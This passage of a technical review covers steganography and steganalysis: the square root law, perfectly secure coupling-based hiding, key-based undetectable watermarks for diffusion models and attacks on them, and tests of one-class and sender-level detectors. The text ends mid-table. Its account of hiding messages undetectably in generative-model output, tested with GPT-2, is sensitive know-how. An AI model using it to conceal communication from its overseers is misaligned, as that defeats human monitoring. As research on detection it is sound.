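Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.5. In an image of a million pixels, the number of 1s varies among covers with a standard deviation of 490. A payload of 10,000 bits lowers the expected count by 1,000, or 2.04 standard deviations, and a detector that counts 1s catches 39% of such images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For an image four times as large, the standard deviation is 980. If the sender still hides one bit per hundred pixels, the payload is 40,000 bits, the shift is 4.08 standard deviations, and the detector catches 96%. To keep the detection rate at 39%, the sender can hide only 20,000 bits.

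Counting 1s proves the first half of the theorem. For the second half, Ker combines Cachin's bound with the relative entropy. Each pixel adds an amount proportional to (m/n)² to the relative entropy, so the total over n pixels is proportional to m²/n. This total tends to zero if m grows more slowly than √n.

The law also holds across a collection of images. A sender who goes from 100 images to 10,000 can hide only ten times as much in total at the same risk of detection, so each image has to carry a tenth as much. A sender who keeps the payload per image fixed eventually faces near-certain detection, according to the review *Information Forensics and Security* (2023).

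Real pixels are not independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to covers in which each value depends on the one before it, although the sender's changes must still be independent of each other. Both proofs assume that the detector knows the cover distribution exactly, which no one-class detector does. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, found a similar law for detectors with imperfect knowledge of the cover source.

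Experiments support the law for real hiding methods. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) tested it on JPEG images from two large collections, using methods that choose where to make changes and detectors with rich features. Detectability stayed roughly constant when the payload grew with the square root of the number of pixels, n. Vlasov found that √n · log n may describe safe payloads more precisely. By that formula, enlarging an image from 256 × 256 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024 multiplies the number of pixels by 16 but the safe payload by only 5.

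The law is a poor guide to the safe payload of any particular photograph. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) rejects it as a practical formula because a uniform image is much less secure than a textured one of the same size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) raises a deeper objection, which is that other mathematical models let the payload grow in direct proportion to the size of the cover, and researchers disagree about which hiding methods are realistic. Which growth rate applies depends mostly on whether the sender can match the cover distribution exactly. Ker's proof requires q to differ from p, because if they are equal the hidden data leave no trace to accumulate.

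### No best test for an unknown method

When P0 and P1 are both known, the likelihood ratio test flags the images with the largest P1(x)/P0(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. Flagging an image x adds P0(x) to the false-alarm rate and P1(x) to the detection rate, so the ratio measures how much detection each unit of false alarm adds.

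A one-class detector has no P1 to put into the ratio, and the best choice for one hiding method can be useless for another. Consider three kinds of image and two hiding methods:

| Kind of image | Share of covers | Share of method A's stego images | Share of method B's stego images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very noisy | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Very smooth | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 98% | 80% | 80% |

A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can flag all very noisy images, which catches 20% of method A's output and none of method B's. If it flags all very smooth images instead, it catches 20% of method B's output and none of method A's. Flagging half of each kind catches 10% of each method's output. A detector can't learn from clean images which option is best, because very noisy and very smooth images are equally rare among them.

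Every one-class detector also misses some stego images, and a sender with a copy of the detector can exploit this by sending only images that it doesn't flag. The detection rate for that sender is zero, whatever the rate for other people using the same hiding software.

Knowing P1 also makes learning easier. Suppose 273 features describe the scene and the camera and have some complicated joint density f. A hidden message affects only one further feature, independent of the rest, and changes its density from g0 to g1. The likelihood ratio is then

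f·g1 / (f·g0) = g1/g0

Because the complicated part, f, cancels, a two-class detector can learn the boundary between covers and stego images without learning f. A one-class density detector has to estimate f·g0 in full, and the amount of data this takes grows very quickly with the number of features. If each feature is cut into ten intervals, five features give 100,000 combinations and ten give ten billion, and a simple density estimate needs clean images in every combination that matters. A flat boundary across ten features has only eleven numbers to learn. One-class methods that draw a boundary instead of estimating a density still have to find the edge in every direction in which a message might move an image.

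### Why low density is a poor sign of abnormality

In high dimensions, the points with the highest density under P0 can be extremely unusual. A detector that flags the images with the lowest density can therefore miss unusual images, even though this test seems a natural substitute for the likelihood ratio.

In the earlier example of 274 independent Gaussian features, each with a mean of 0, the density is highest where every feature is exactly 0, about 10⁵⁹ times as high as at a typical clean image. Yet clean images almost never come near that point. Their squared distance from it averages 274, and only about one in 4,000 has a squared distance below 200. The region around the centre has so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability, despite its very high density. If a hiding method halved the variance of every feature, its stego images would have an average squared distance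 of 137. A detector that flags low densities would pass all of them because their densities would be unusually high.

Neural networks that estimate densities show the same behaviour on real pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The networks assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to their training photographs. House numbers vary less, so they lie near the middle of the learned distribution, like the points near zero in the Gaussian example.

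In a follow-up, Nalisnick and three of the same colleagues proposed testing for typicality instead. The test averages −log p(x) over a group of images and flags the group if the result is too far above or below the model's entropy, which is the value expected for clean images. It would catch the method that halves the variance. It also becomes more sensitive as the group grows. A message that shifts one of the 274 features by 3 standard deviations changes the average by 4.5, but −log p(x) for a single clean image has a standard deviation of 11.7. With 100 images, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1.17, and the test catches about 89% of groups carrying such a message at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

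Typicality is still a single number, so an abnormal image can have the same value as a clean one. An image whose 274 features all equal 1, for example, has a squared distance of 274, which is the clean average. It passes the typicality test even though no clean image would have those features.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) makes a more general criticism, that a density depends on the scale used to measure the features. For example, one could replace a feature by its percentile among clean images. This reversible change loses no information, but percentiles are spread evenly, so every image then has the same density. Neither low density nor typicality can then single out any image, even with a perfect model of P0. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies P1 and P0 by the same factor, which cancels.

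A density score can still work well with suitable features, but choosing those features and their scale means guessing what hidden messages look like, even if the detector never trains on a stego image.

### Hiding that leaves the distribution unchanged

If P1 equals P0, then ε is 0, and Cachin's formula implies that the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags 1% of covers also flags 1% of stego images, and examining more images doesn't help. Steganographers call such a system perfectly secure. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin studied how much data such a system can hide when covers consist of independent values from one known distribution. In that case, the payload can grow in proportion to the size of the cover, so the square root law doesn't apply.

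A theorem by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describes all perfectly secure procedures through couplings. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that preserves both. Suppose the next bit of an encrypted message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a generator produces four images with a probability of 25% each. A joint distribution can tie 0 to two of the images and 1 to the other two. Each image still appears 25% of the time, but a receiver who knows the arrangement learns the bit. The theorem has two parts:

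- A procedure is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of the message distribution and the cover distribution produces it.
- Among perfectly secure procedures, those based on a coupling with the lowest possible entropy transmit the most information. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates this part formally.

Perfect security requires that the sender knows the cover distribution exactly, that the encrypted message follows its assumed distribution (normally uniform random bits), and that the investigator only observes. Finding the lowest-entropy coupling is hard, but an approximation that is still a coupling reduces only the payload, not the security. The payload per image can't exceed the entropy of the generator's output, so a generator that returns the same image every time can't hide a message.

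*Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) reports that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-2, which generates text, and WaveRNN, which generates audio. In a trade-press article, *Steganography breakthrough could be a gift for hackers*, the developers suggest that steganography may have beaten statistical detection that relies on public communications alone. The theorem supports this claim for the output of an exactly known generator, but not for camera photographs, whose distribution nobody knows exactly.

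### Hiding that depends on a secret key

A sender can also settle for leaving a difference that no feasible computation can find. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define this through a game in which a warden receives either innocent communications or ones with hidden messages and has to tell which. The warden knows the hiding program, can sample from the innocent source, may even choose the messages, and lacks only the secret key. The warden's advantage is the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With an advantage of one in a million, a detector that flags 1% of covers flags at most 1.0001% of stego images.

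Hopper and his co-authors prove that secure steganography in this sense is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can sample from the innocent source, taking account of everything sent so far. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The result also assumes that the source keeps producing some randomness, that sampling it doesn't help anyone break the cryptography, and that the warden has limited computing time.

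The sender needs only samples from P0, not a formula for it. With a camera, the sender can get them by taking more photographs, as an innocent user would. Ker points out that sampling until a cover matches the message takes a lot of work and allows only a very small payload. An image generator draws new samples as part of its ordinary operation.

Undetectable watermarks, which are hidden marks that only the holder of a key can find, apply similar ideas to generators. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) proposed replacing a generator's random numbers with codewords that look random without the key but remain recognisable with it, even after some damage. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applied this to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. The code sets only the signs of the starting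 noise.

Their theorem covers algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some power of n, the number of values in the starting noise. If the code is pseudorandom, the advantage of any such algorithm shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c, however it chooses its prompts. This is because the generator does the same thing to the noise in both cases, so anyone who could tell the images apart could also tell the noise apart. Compressing or resizing all the images afterwards doesn't weaken the argument.

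The code's security depends on the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to recover a secret string of bits from many reports of whether randomly chosen groups of those bits have an odd or even sum, when some of the reports are wrong. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) cites the same assumption for its codes. The mark can also carry a message. Gunn and colleagues stored up to 2,500 bits, or about 300 characters, in an image that was not altered afterwards.

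Undetectability against an observer with limited computing power is weaker than perfect security. The survey *SoK* (2024) uses this weaker definition because undetectability against unlimited computing power is impossible when a key of fixed length is reused over enough images. The reused key leaves a pattern that an observer with enough computing power to try every key could find. A perfectly secure system avoids this by using fresh secret randomness for each message.

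### Where real systems depart from the theorems

For photographs, the assumption that the sender knows P0 exactly is the first to fail. A sender who alters a camera image has only a model of what such images look like, and Filler and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever build a perfectly secure system for covers as complex as digital media. Most software for hiding messages in photographs doesn't try to be perfectly secure. The messages it hides leave some trace, and the square root law applies to them.

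A proof that a generator's watermark is undetectable can fail to cover the way the watermark is used. Gaussian Shading, another watermark for diffusion models, confines the starting noise to one fixed region chosen by the key. Its designers proved that a single watermarked image has the same distribution as an ordinary one, which is true if the key is random and unknown. But in practice an operator uses one key for many images, so they all start from the same region. Gunn and colleagues found that this made images from the same prompt visibly alike. For a prompt about a rose breaking through ice, the flower always appeared in the same place. A detector can catch this by comparing sets of images, but not by testing them one at a time.

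Theorems about pseudorandom codes describe what happens as n grows, but a real generator has a fixed n. Gunn and colleagues warn that their experiments didn't strictly meet the proof's conditions, and advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) then attacked the scheme in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. Some of their attacks detect a watermark with about 4 million operations, which a laptop can do easily. Another recovers part of the secret key, and takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations on the image scheme, while cryptographers usually require that an attack take at least 2¹²⁸. A third exploits keys that the software happened to generate badly.

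These attacks start from the public key, which in some versions of the scheme lets anyone add a watermark. If an operator keeps the whole key secret, investigators don't have that starting point. Wang and colleagues also propose larger parameters to prevent key recovery and a new procedure that makes weak keys much rarer.

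## Laboratory tests on photographs

One-class detectors catch about half of the large messages that older programs hide in photographs, if the clean training images come from the same source as the photographs being tested. They do much worse with short messages, unfamiliar cameras and newer hiding methods.

### Five programs and 40,000 photographs

In 2004, Lyu and Farid tested their enclosing-sphere detector on 40,000 colour photographs from a single website. The photographers had used many films, cameras and lenses and then scanned the results. The files were JPEGs, typically 600 by 400 pixels and about 86 kilobytes. Lyu and Farid trained the detector on 32,000 of the photographs and measured false alarms on the other 8,000.

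The 216 features came from the central 256 by 256 pixels of each image. Half measured errors in predicting the strength of each detail. For a vertical detail in the green channel, for example, the prediction used nine other values: its four neighbours, the same place at a coarser scale, two diagonal details, and the matching details in red and blue. A two-class detector caught 69.7% of the largest messages hidden by one program, F5, in colour images, but only 5.1% after the same images were converted to greyscale.

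The hidden messages were small square pictures 80, 40, 20 or 10 pixels wide. Lyu and Farid hid them with five free programs: Jsteg, Outguess, F5, Jphide and Steghide. They also ran a pair of two-class detectors on the same photographs, one trained on Jsteg images and the other on Jsteg and F5 images.

With four spheres, the one-class detector had a false-alarm rate of 1.0% and caught 65.7% of the largest Jsteg messages. The two-class detector caught 95.2% of them, which is unsurprising because, unlike the one-class detector, it had trained on Jsteg images. Outguess, Jphide and Steghide allow a fairer comparison because none of the detectors had trained on them. The table shows detection rates averaged over these three programs.

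| Message | Two-class, trained on Jsteg | Two-class, trained on Jsteg and F5 | One-class, four spheres | One-class, one sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8 kilobytes | 55.9% | 74.2% | 54.4% | 14.7% |
| 4.7 kilobytes | 44.6% | 59.5% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| 1.2 kilobytes | 21.5% | 31.1% | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| 0.3 kilobytes | 3.3% | 5.6% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

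The four-sphere detector caught the largest messages about as well as the two-class detector trained only on Jsteg, and it did better on the two smallest sizes. Its advantage was clearest on F5, which neither detector had seen in training. The four-sphere detector caught 28.3% of the 1.2-kilobyte F5 messages, while the two-class detector caught 7.1%.

But adding F5 to the two-class training set reversed most of this. The detector trained on two programs beat the one-class detector on the three unseen programs at every size except the smallest. So training on a few more known programs may work better against unknown ones than training only on clean images. Lyu and Farid expected a two-class detector trained on all the programs to outperform theirs. They argued that the one-class detector is simpler to train and more likely to catch programs nobody has seen.

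The one-sphere and four-sphere columns are hard to compare because their false-alarm rates differ tenfold. The single sphere flagged about 8 of the 8,000 clean photographs, and the four spheres flagged about 80. In their 2006 paper, Lyu and Farid found that cutting a two-class detector's false alarms from 1% to 0.1% lowered its detection rate for the largest messages from 78.2% to 70.7%. If a one-class detector responds similarly, the stricter threshold explains only a small part of the difference between 14.7% and 54.4%, and most of the improvement comes from the closer fit of four spheres.

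### Was the detector responding to the messages?

The single sphere detected 14.6% of the Steghide images with the largest message, then 12.9%, 14.1% and 15.3% as the message shrank. The detection rate hardly changed, even though the largest message had 64 times as many pixels as the smallest. If the detector were responding to the changes that carry the message, its detection rate should fall towards the false-alarm rate of 0.1% as those changes become fewer.

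One possible explanation is that the detector was responding to how the software wrote the files. A hiding program has to save a new JPEG, and some programs decompress the picture and compress it again. Lyu and Farid kept the original's quality setting to minimise traces of a second compression, but other differences can remain. The tests by Beneš, Hofer and Böhme showed that even a different version of the same JPEG library can change features enough to disrupt a detector.

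Another hint comes from Jsteg, which in its original version fills the coefficients in order from the top of the image. The detector's features came only from the central region, which begins 72 rows down in a photograph 400 pixels high. According to the 2006 paper, 0.3 kilobytes is about 5% of an average photograph's capacity, so a message of this size would usually end above this region. The four-sphere detector still flagged 12.3% of the images with messages of this size.

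It is also possible that many clean photographs lie just inside the sphere, where any small change would push them out. But larger Steghide messages should then have pushed out many more.

One result counts against the file-processing explanation, which therefore remains unproven. If a program leaves a trace in every file, a two-class detector trained on the program's output should learn that trace. But the two-class detector trained on Jsteg and F5 flagged only 7.3% of images with the smallest Jsteg messages and 2.7% of those with the smallest F5 messages, fewer than the one-class detector did.

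To check whether the detector responds to file processing rather than to the hidden message, researchers could run clean photographs through each program with an empty message, or save them again with the same JPEG settings, and count how many it flags. Lyu and Farid report no such control. Without it, the one-class detector's advantage on the smallest messages is weak evidence that it can find small messages. If the detector responds to file processing, it would also flag innocent photographs that other software has saved again, as many websites do to every upload.

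### A second set of results that looks like an error

The 2006 paper appears to give much better results for one-class detection. There, Lyu and Farid used 432 features and six spheres, and concluded that going without stego images cost only a little accuracy:

| Share of capacity used | Two-class, 2006 | One-class, 2006 | One-class with four spheres, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 56.1% |
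| 78% | 64.5% | 61.5% | 37.2% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 27.2% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 5.4% | 13.1% |

Each figure is an average over the same five programs. The 2004 column matches that paper's four message sizes to these rows in order. For the largest message, the 2004 paper lists 18.8 kilobytes, while the 2006 paper lists 6.0 kilobytes, which it gives as the full capacity of an average photograph.

The 2006 one-class figures are identical to results that the 2004 paper reports for the two-class detector trained on Jsteg and F5. That detector's rates for the largest message were 92.4%, 78.6%, 69.7%, 64.4% and 79.6%, which average 76.9%. The 2006 paper gives the same average, maximum and minimum for the one-class detector. These also agree at the other three message sizes, so 12 numbers match to one decimal place.

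A different detector with twice as many features is unlikely to produce all 12 by chance. Most likely, the older two-class results were mislabeled as one-class. The 2006 figures therefore can't support the claim that one-class detection is nearly as accurate as two-class detection, and the 2004 figures are the better guide.

Even if the figures were correct, they might not describe a detector fitted to clean images alone. Lyu and Farid say they chose the settings of all their detectors with a search that measured accuracy on both clean and stego images. Also, half of the 432 features described phase, meaning how the positions of details line up, and these improved even the two-class detector only slightly. Such features do more harm in a one-class detector, which can't learn to ignore them.

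### Other ways to fit the clean images

Rodriguez, Peterson and Agaian (2007), in *Steganography anomaly detection using simple one-class classification*, compared a one-class support vector machine with a Parzen density estimate on photographs from mobile phones. The Parzen estimate did better, and they say this is most likely because it generalises less. Its closer fit to the clean images leaves less room for similar stego images to pass as clean. The Parzen estimate should work best when new photographs closely resemble the training set, but its close fit could cause false alarms when a new phone model appears.

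Pevný and Fridrich addressed the general problem in *Novelty Detection in Blind Steganalysis*, which Binghamton University's *Publications* lists among the papers of a September 2008 workshop in Oxford. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) cite it in *New Blind Steganalysis Framework Combining Image Retrieval and Outlier Detection* for the claim that a detector trained only on clean images can cope with new hiding methods. They add that small messages are much harder to detect and that such a detector may do no better than guessing on images from a different source than its training images.

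*Steganography in Digital Media* (Fridrich, 2010) covers two general detectors for JPEG images. The first is a two-class detector trained on clean images and stego images from several programs, and it is tested separately on known and unknown programs. The second is a one-class neighbour machine, which scores an image by how isolated it is from nearby clean images.

### Photographs from other sources

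Lyu and Farid's clean test photographs came from the same website as the training photographs, so the false-alarm rate of 1.0% applies only to that source. In 2006, they changed only the JPEG quality setting and retested a two-class detector. A detector trained at quality 90 had a false-alarm rate of 1.2% on new images of that quality and 22.6% on images of quality 70. For a detector trained at quality 70, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 8.7% when it was tested at quality 90, and the average detection rate fell from 54.4% to 19.2%. Lyu and Farid called both detectors largely useless on images of a different quality from the training images.

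Wu and colleagues tested one-class detectors across cameras, using 10,248 photographs from the Dresden Image Database, a public collection made under controlled conditions. The photographs came from ten camera models, with two to five cameras of each. For every model, they took 100 test photographs from one camera and used photographs from the other cameras as a reference collection. They hid messages with nsF5 (a revised version of F5) and with MB1 and MB2, which try to preserve a statistical model of the JPEG coefficients.

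Their idea was to build a small training set for each suspect image:

1. Measure 69 features that reflect how the camera fills in missing colours.
2. Find the 200 reference photographs with the most similar values.
3. Compute the 274 PF-274 features of the suspect image and the 200 references, and whiten them.
4. Score how far the suspect image stands out, using either the local outlier factor or a one-class support vector machine.

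About two-thirds of the retrieved photographs came from the right camera model. Hidden messages barely affected the search. With nsF5, the share was 66.5% at a payload of 0.05 bpnc and 65.4% at 0.6 bpnc.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 200 references chosen at random. They also trained a two-class detector on photographs from a different source, using the same hiding method and payload as in the test images. The table gives the AUC of each detector, averaged over 50 repetitions.

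| Method and payload (bpnc) | Similar references, outlier factor | Similar references, one-class machine | Random references, outlier factor | Random references, one-class machine | Two-class, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nsF5, 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.498 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| nsF5, 0.2 | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.446 | 0.546 |
| nsF5, 0.4 | 0.707 | 0.685 | 0.497 | 0.455 | 0.626 |
| nsF5, 0.6 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.536 | 0.499 | 0.719 |
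| MB2, 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.523 | 0.492 | 0.445 | 0.556 |
| MB2, 0.2 | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.565 | 0.509 | 0.737 |
| MB2, 0.6 | 0.974 | 0.854 | 0.813 | 0.736 | 0.905 |

With random references, the one-class machine could not detect nsF5 even at 0.6 bpnc, where its AUC was 0.499. With similar references, its AUC was 0.807. The random references covered all ten camera models, including the one that took the suspect image. Photographs from ten models occupy such a wide region of feature space that a stego image from one model can easily fall within the range of clean images from the others. Adding more cameras to a single training set may therefore reduce false alarms but cause the detector to miss more messages.

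For large payloads, knowing the camera helped more than knowing the hiding method. At 0.6 bpnc, the outlier factor with similar references beat the two-class detector on all three hiding methods, although the two-class detector had been trained on the exact method and payload, using photographs from another source. For nsF5 at 0.2 bpnc or less, no detector in the table did much better than guessing. Wu and colleagues did not test a two-class detector trained on the 200 similar photographs and stego copies of them, which would have combined knowledge of the camera and the hiding method.

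Some AUCs for random references are below 0.5, which means the stego images tended to score as more normal than the clean ones. An unchanged copy of each clean image would give exactly 0.5, so small payloads evidently moved the score in the wrong direction. Slight changes may shift many photographs towards the centre of the clean region, or saving the stego file may have altered something besides the message, but the averages don't show which.

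The size of the reference set also matters. At 0.3 bpnc, accuracy rose steeply as the number of references grew from 50, peaked at around 150 and then declined slightly. According to Wu and colleagues, a stego image doesn't stand out among too few photographs, and the greater variety in a larger set hides it again. The share of photographs from the right camera model also fell as the set grew.

The method depends on having suitable references. In this experiment, every suspect photograph came from a camera model in the reference collection. A photograph from a model outside the collection would still get its 200 nearest matches, but all would come from other cameras. An analyst could partly guard against this by declining to judge images whose matches are too distant.

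### Detectors that can answer "don't know"

In *A mishmash of methods for mitigating the model mismatch mess*, Ker and Pevný (2014) tested a detector that can leave a case undecided. They used 9,000 photographs from each of nine Flickr users, according to Pevný's report on the project.

Ker and Pevný first measured how much the users' photographs differed. For each user, they trained a two-class detector on 6,000 photographs, then let the other eight users' detectors vote on the remaining 3,000. The average error was 4.4%, but it ranged from 0.6% for one user to 13.7% for another. Much of this variation came from where each user's clean images lay in feature space. When they subtracted each user's average clean features, the highest error fell to 7.8% and the average to 3.9%, but one user's error rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

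The same correction should help a one-class detector even more, because such a detector treats a shift in location as a sign of a hidden message. But the correction requires photographs from the suspect user that the analyst knows are clean.

The detector that can abstain combines two one-class support vector machines, one that learns the region occupied by clean images and one that learns the region occupied by stego images. An image inside only the clean region passes, and an image inside only the stego region raises an alarm. The detector returns "don't know" if the image lies in neither region, because it is unlike anything in the training data, or in both, because the evidence conflicts.

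Ker and Pevný compared this pair with an ordinary two-class support vector machine, first on photographs from users in the training set and then on photographs from other users. They tuned the pair separately for each group.

| Detector and test images | False alarms | Missed messages | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class, familiar users | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Pair tuned for familiar users, familiar users | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23.8% |
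| Pair tuned for unfamiliar users, familiar users | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19.8% |
| Two-class, unfamiliar users | 16.5% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Pair tuned for familiar users, unfamiliar users | 4.1% | 0.8% | 54.2% |
| Pair tuned for unfamiliar users, unfamiliar users | 2.8% | 1.0% | 53.9% |

For unfamiliar users, false alarms fell from 16.5% to about 3–4%, but the pair left more than half of the images unclassified. If it left clean and stego images unclassified equally often, it classified about 46% of the clean ones. It wrongly flagged about 9% of those under the first tuning and 6% under the second, so the improvement among classified images is smaller than the drop in the table. On the same assumption, it detected about 45% of all stego images, compared with 94% for the two-class detector.

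Abstaining can still be worthwhile when an investigator has many images from the same person. Ker and Pevný rated the detectors with a measure of how well their answers separate clean from stego images, which counts each "don't know" as lost evidence. If r is the false-alarm rate, m the miss rate and u the undecided share, the measure is

d = (1 − r − m) √(1 − u) / (√(r(1 − r)) + √(m(1 − m)))

For unfamiliar users, d was 1.28 for the two-class detector and 2.26 or 2.47 for the pair, depending on the tuning. Pooling independent images multiplies d by the square root of their number. The pair would therefore need about 30% as many images from one sender to match the two-class detector's reliability.

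One of the pair's two detectors was trained on stego images, so the pair is not a one-class detector in the usual sense. Known stego images were also used to reduce its features from 7,850 to 20. The results show how well abstaining works when the hiding method is known, but they give little evidence about unknown methods. Images made with a new method might fall outside both regions, and the pair would then return "don't know" instead of raising an alarm.

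The undecided images also indicate how the clean-image half would perform alone, since it would have flagged all of them. Depending on the tuning, 4.6% or 8.2% of images fell outside both regions for familiar users, and 35.6% or 42.5% for unfamiliar users. If clean and stego images fell outside both regions equally often, the clean-image half would have had a false-alarm rate of at least 40% for unfamiliar users, including the false alarms that the pair also raised. That rate would make it useless for screening, even without accounting for how rare hidden messages are.

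### Larger feature sets and newer hiding methods

F5, MB1 and MB2 are old methods, and later ones choose more carefully where to make changes. Wu and colleagues tested two later methods, J-UNIWARD and UED, with similar references and a payload of 0.6 bpnc. They also replaced PF-274 with DCTR, a rich feature set developed for two-class detectors. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Hiding method | PF-274, outlier factor | PF-274, one-class machine | DCTR, outlier factor | DCTR, one-class machine |
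|---|---|---|---|---|
| nsF5 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.541 | 0.499 |
| MB1 | 0.941 | 0.847 | 0.536 | 0.494 |
| MB2 | 0.974 | 0.854 | 0.555 | 0.507 |
| UED | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| J-UNIWARD | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.507 | 0.494 |

With the rich features, the detectors could barely detect messages hidden by the older methods. For MB2, the AUC of the outlier factor fell from 0.974 to 0.555. Wu and colleagues suggest that distance measurements fail easily when there are many features. This fits the earlier calculation, in which irrelevant features masked a large shift in a single feature.

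For J-UNIWARD, both feature sets gave results close to guessing, although the payload was large. At 0.6 bpnc, a photograph with 50,000 non-zero coefficients would hold 3,750 characters, which is more than a page of text. Wu and colleagues consider the failure normal because J-UNIWARD is hard to detect even after training on examples, but this explanation is less convincing for such a large payload than for a small one.

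They propose combining rich features with several outlier detectors instead of one. This might help if each detector examined a small group of features, since noise would then be less likely to hide a strong deviation in one group. But someone has to choose the groups, and the obvious way to find which ones respond to J-UNIWARD is to examine J-UNIWARD images, which would mean no longer relying only on clean images.

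## Tests that search for an unusual sender

Photographs from an unfamiliar camera trigger false alarms because the detector compares them with clean images from other sources. Ker and Pevný tried to avoid this by comparing senders rather than single images. They considered a network on which many people each send many images, and looked for the sender whose images, taken together, differ most from everyone else's. If most senders are innocent, the majority's images show what clean images on that network look like and how much they normally differ from one innocent sender to another. The investigator needs no training set and doesn't have to know which program hid the messages.

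Their first version, from 2011, sorted senders into clusters. Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, replaced the clusters with the local outlier factor, which was more accurate and could rank senders by suspicion. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the features of every image. For JPEG files, Ker and Pevný used PF-274.
2. Whiten the features across the whole network, and drop combinations with a variance below 0.01.
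3. Measure the distance between every pair of senders.
4. Use these distances to compute each sender's local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a sender is with how isolated their ten nearest neighbours are.
5. Rank the senders from most to least isolated.

### The distance between two senders

The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For senders X and Y with n images each, Pevný estimates it as

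MMD(X, Y) = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)]

The sum runs over all pairs i < j. Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the features of each sender's image i, and the kernel k measures how similar two images are. The first two terms compare images from the same sender, and the last two compare images from different senders. If both senders draw their images from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average.

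The simplest kernel is the linear one, k(x, y) = x·y, which turns the bracket into (xᵢ − yᵢ)·(xⱼ − yⱼ). Suppose there is one feature, and its values are 1, 2 and 3 for X's three images and 4, 5 and 6 for Y's. Every difference is −3, so every product is 9 and the MMD is 9, the squared distance between the averages, 2 and 5. If Y's values were all 2, the differences would be −1, 0 and 1, and the MMD would be −1/3. The averages would then be equal, but an estimate from so few images can fall slightly below zero. The linear kernel compares only averages, so it can't detect that X's images vary and Y's don't.

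Evidence adds up across a sender's images here too. If a message shifts a feature by half a standard deviation in every image, the feature's average over 100 independent images shifts by 5 times the standard deviation of that average.

### One guilty sender among up to 1,600

To test the method, Ker and Pevný downloaded more than 4 million public images from a leading social network, posted by over 70,000 people who described themselves as members of Oxford University. They chose 4,000 of these people at random and 200 images from each. All the images had the same JPEG quality setting and most were similar in size, but they were otherwise mixed. Some people used two or three cameras, and some of the files were scans, mosaics or synthetic pictures. Ker and Pevný kept these because a real investigator would encounter them.

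Each trial used 100, 400 or 1,600 of these people, with 100 images from each. Ker and Pevný hid a message in the images of one person, the guilty sender. They repeated every setting 500 times with different people and recorded the guilty sender's average rank. Among 100 senders, perfect detection gives an average rank of 1 and guessing gives 50.5.

The method correctly identified a guilty sender who used F5 when the payload was above about 0.15 bits per non-zero coefficient, counted over all 100 images. If each image has 50,000 non-zero coefficients, that is about 94,000 characters, or 15,000 words. The method is suited to finding people who send a lot of hidden data, and it could easily miss someone who sends one short note. *The Steganographer is the Outlier* (Ker and Pevný, 2014) describes it as reliable against some of the standard hiding methods available to non-experts. Those methods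 are older than J-UNIWARD, which outlier detectors could barely detect in single images.

Ker and Pevný assumed that none of the downloaded images already contained a message. This is plausible because the network recompresses uploads, which makes programs that hide messages hard to use there. If some of the people treated as innocent had hidden messages in their images, the results understate the method's accuracy. Ker and Pevný added their own messages after downloading the images, so the experiment represents a network that delivers files unchanged, such as email.

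### Spreading or concentrating the message

A sender with 100 images has to decide how much data to put in each. Ker and Pevný tested four strategies:

- Greedy: use as few images as possible, taking account of how much each can hold.
- Maximum: use as few images as possible without knowing their capacities.
- Linear: use every image, in proportion to its capacity.
- Even: put the same amount in every image.

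The strategies that accounted for capacity were harder to detect. The greedy strategy was the hardest to detect with the linear kernel, because an image's whitened features move less than proportionally as its payload grows. Pevný attributes this to noise in the whitened features.

Suppose that a full image shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations, while an image filled to a tenth of its capacity shifts it by 1. The sender can hide the same message by filling 10 images or by using a tenth of the capacity of all 100. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among clean images, the two choices have these effects on the sender's set:

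| | 10 full images | 100 images filled to a tenth |
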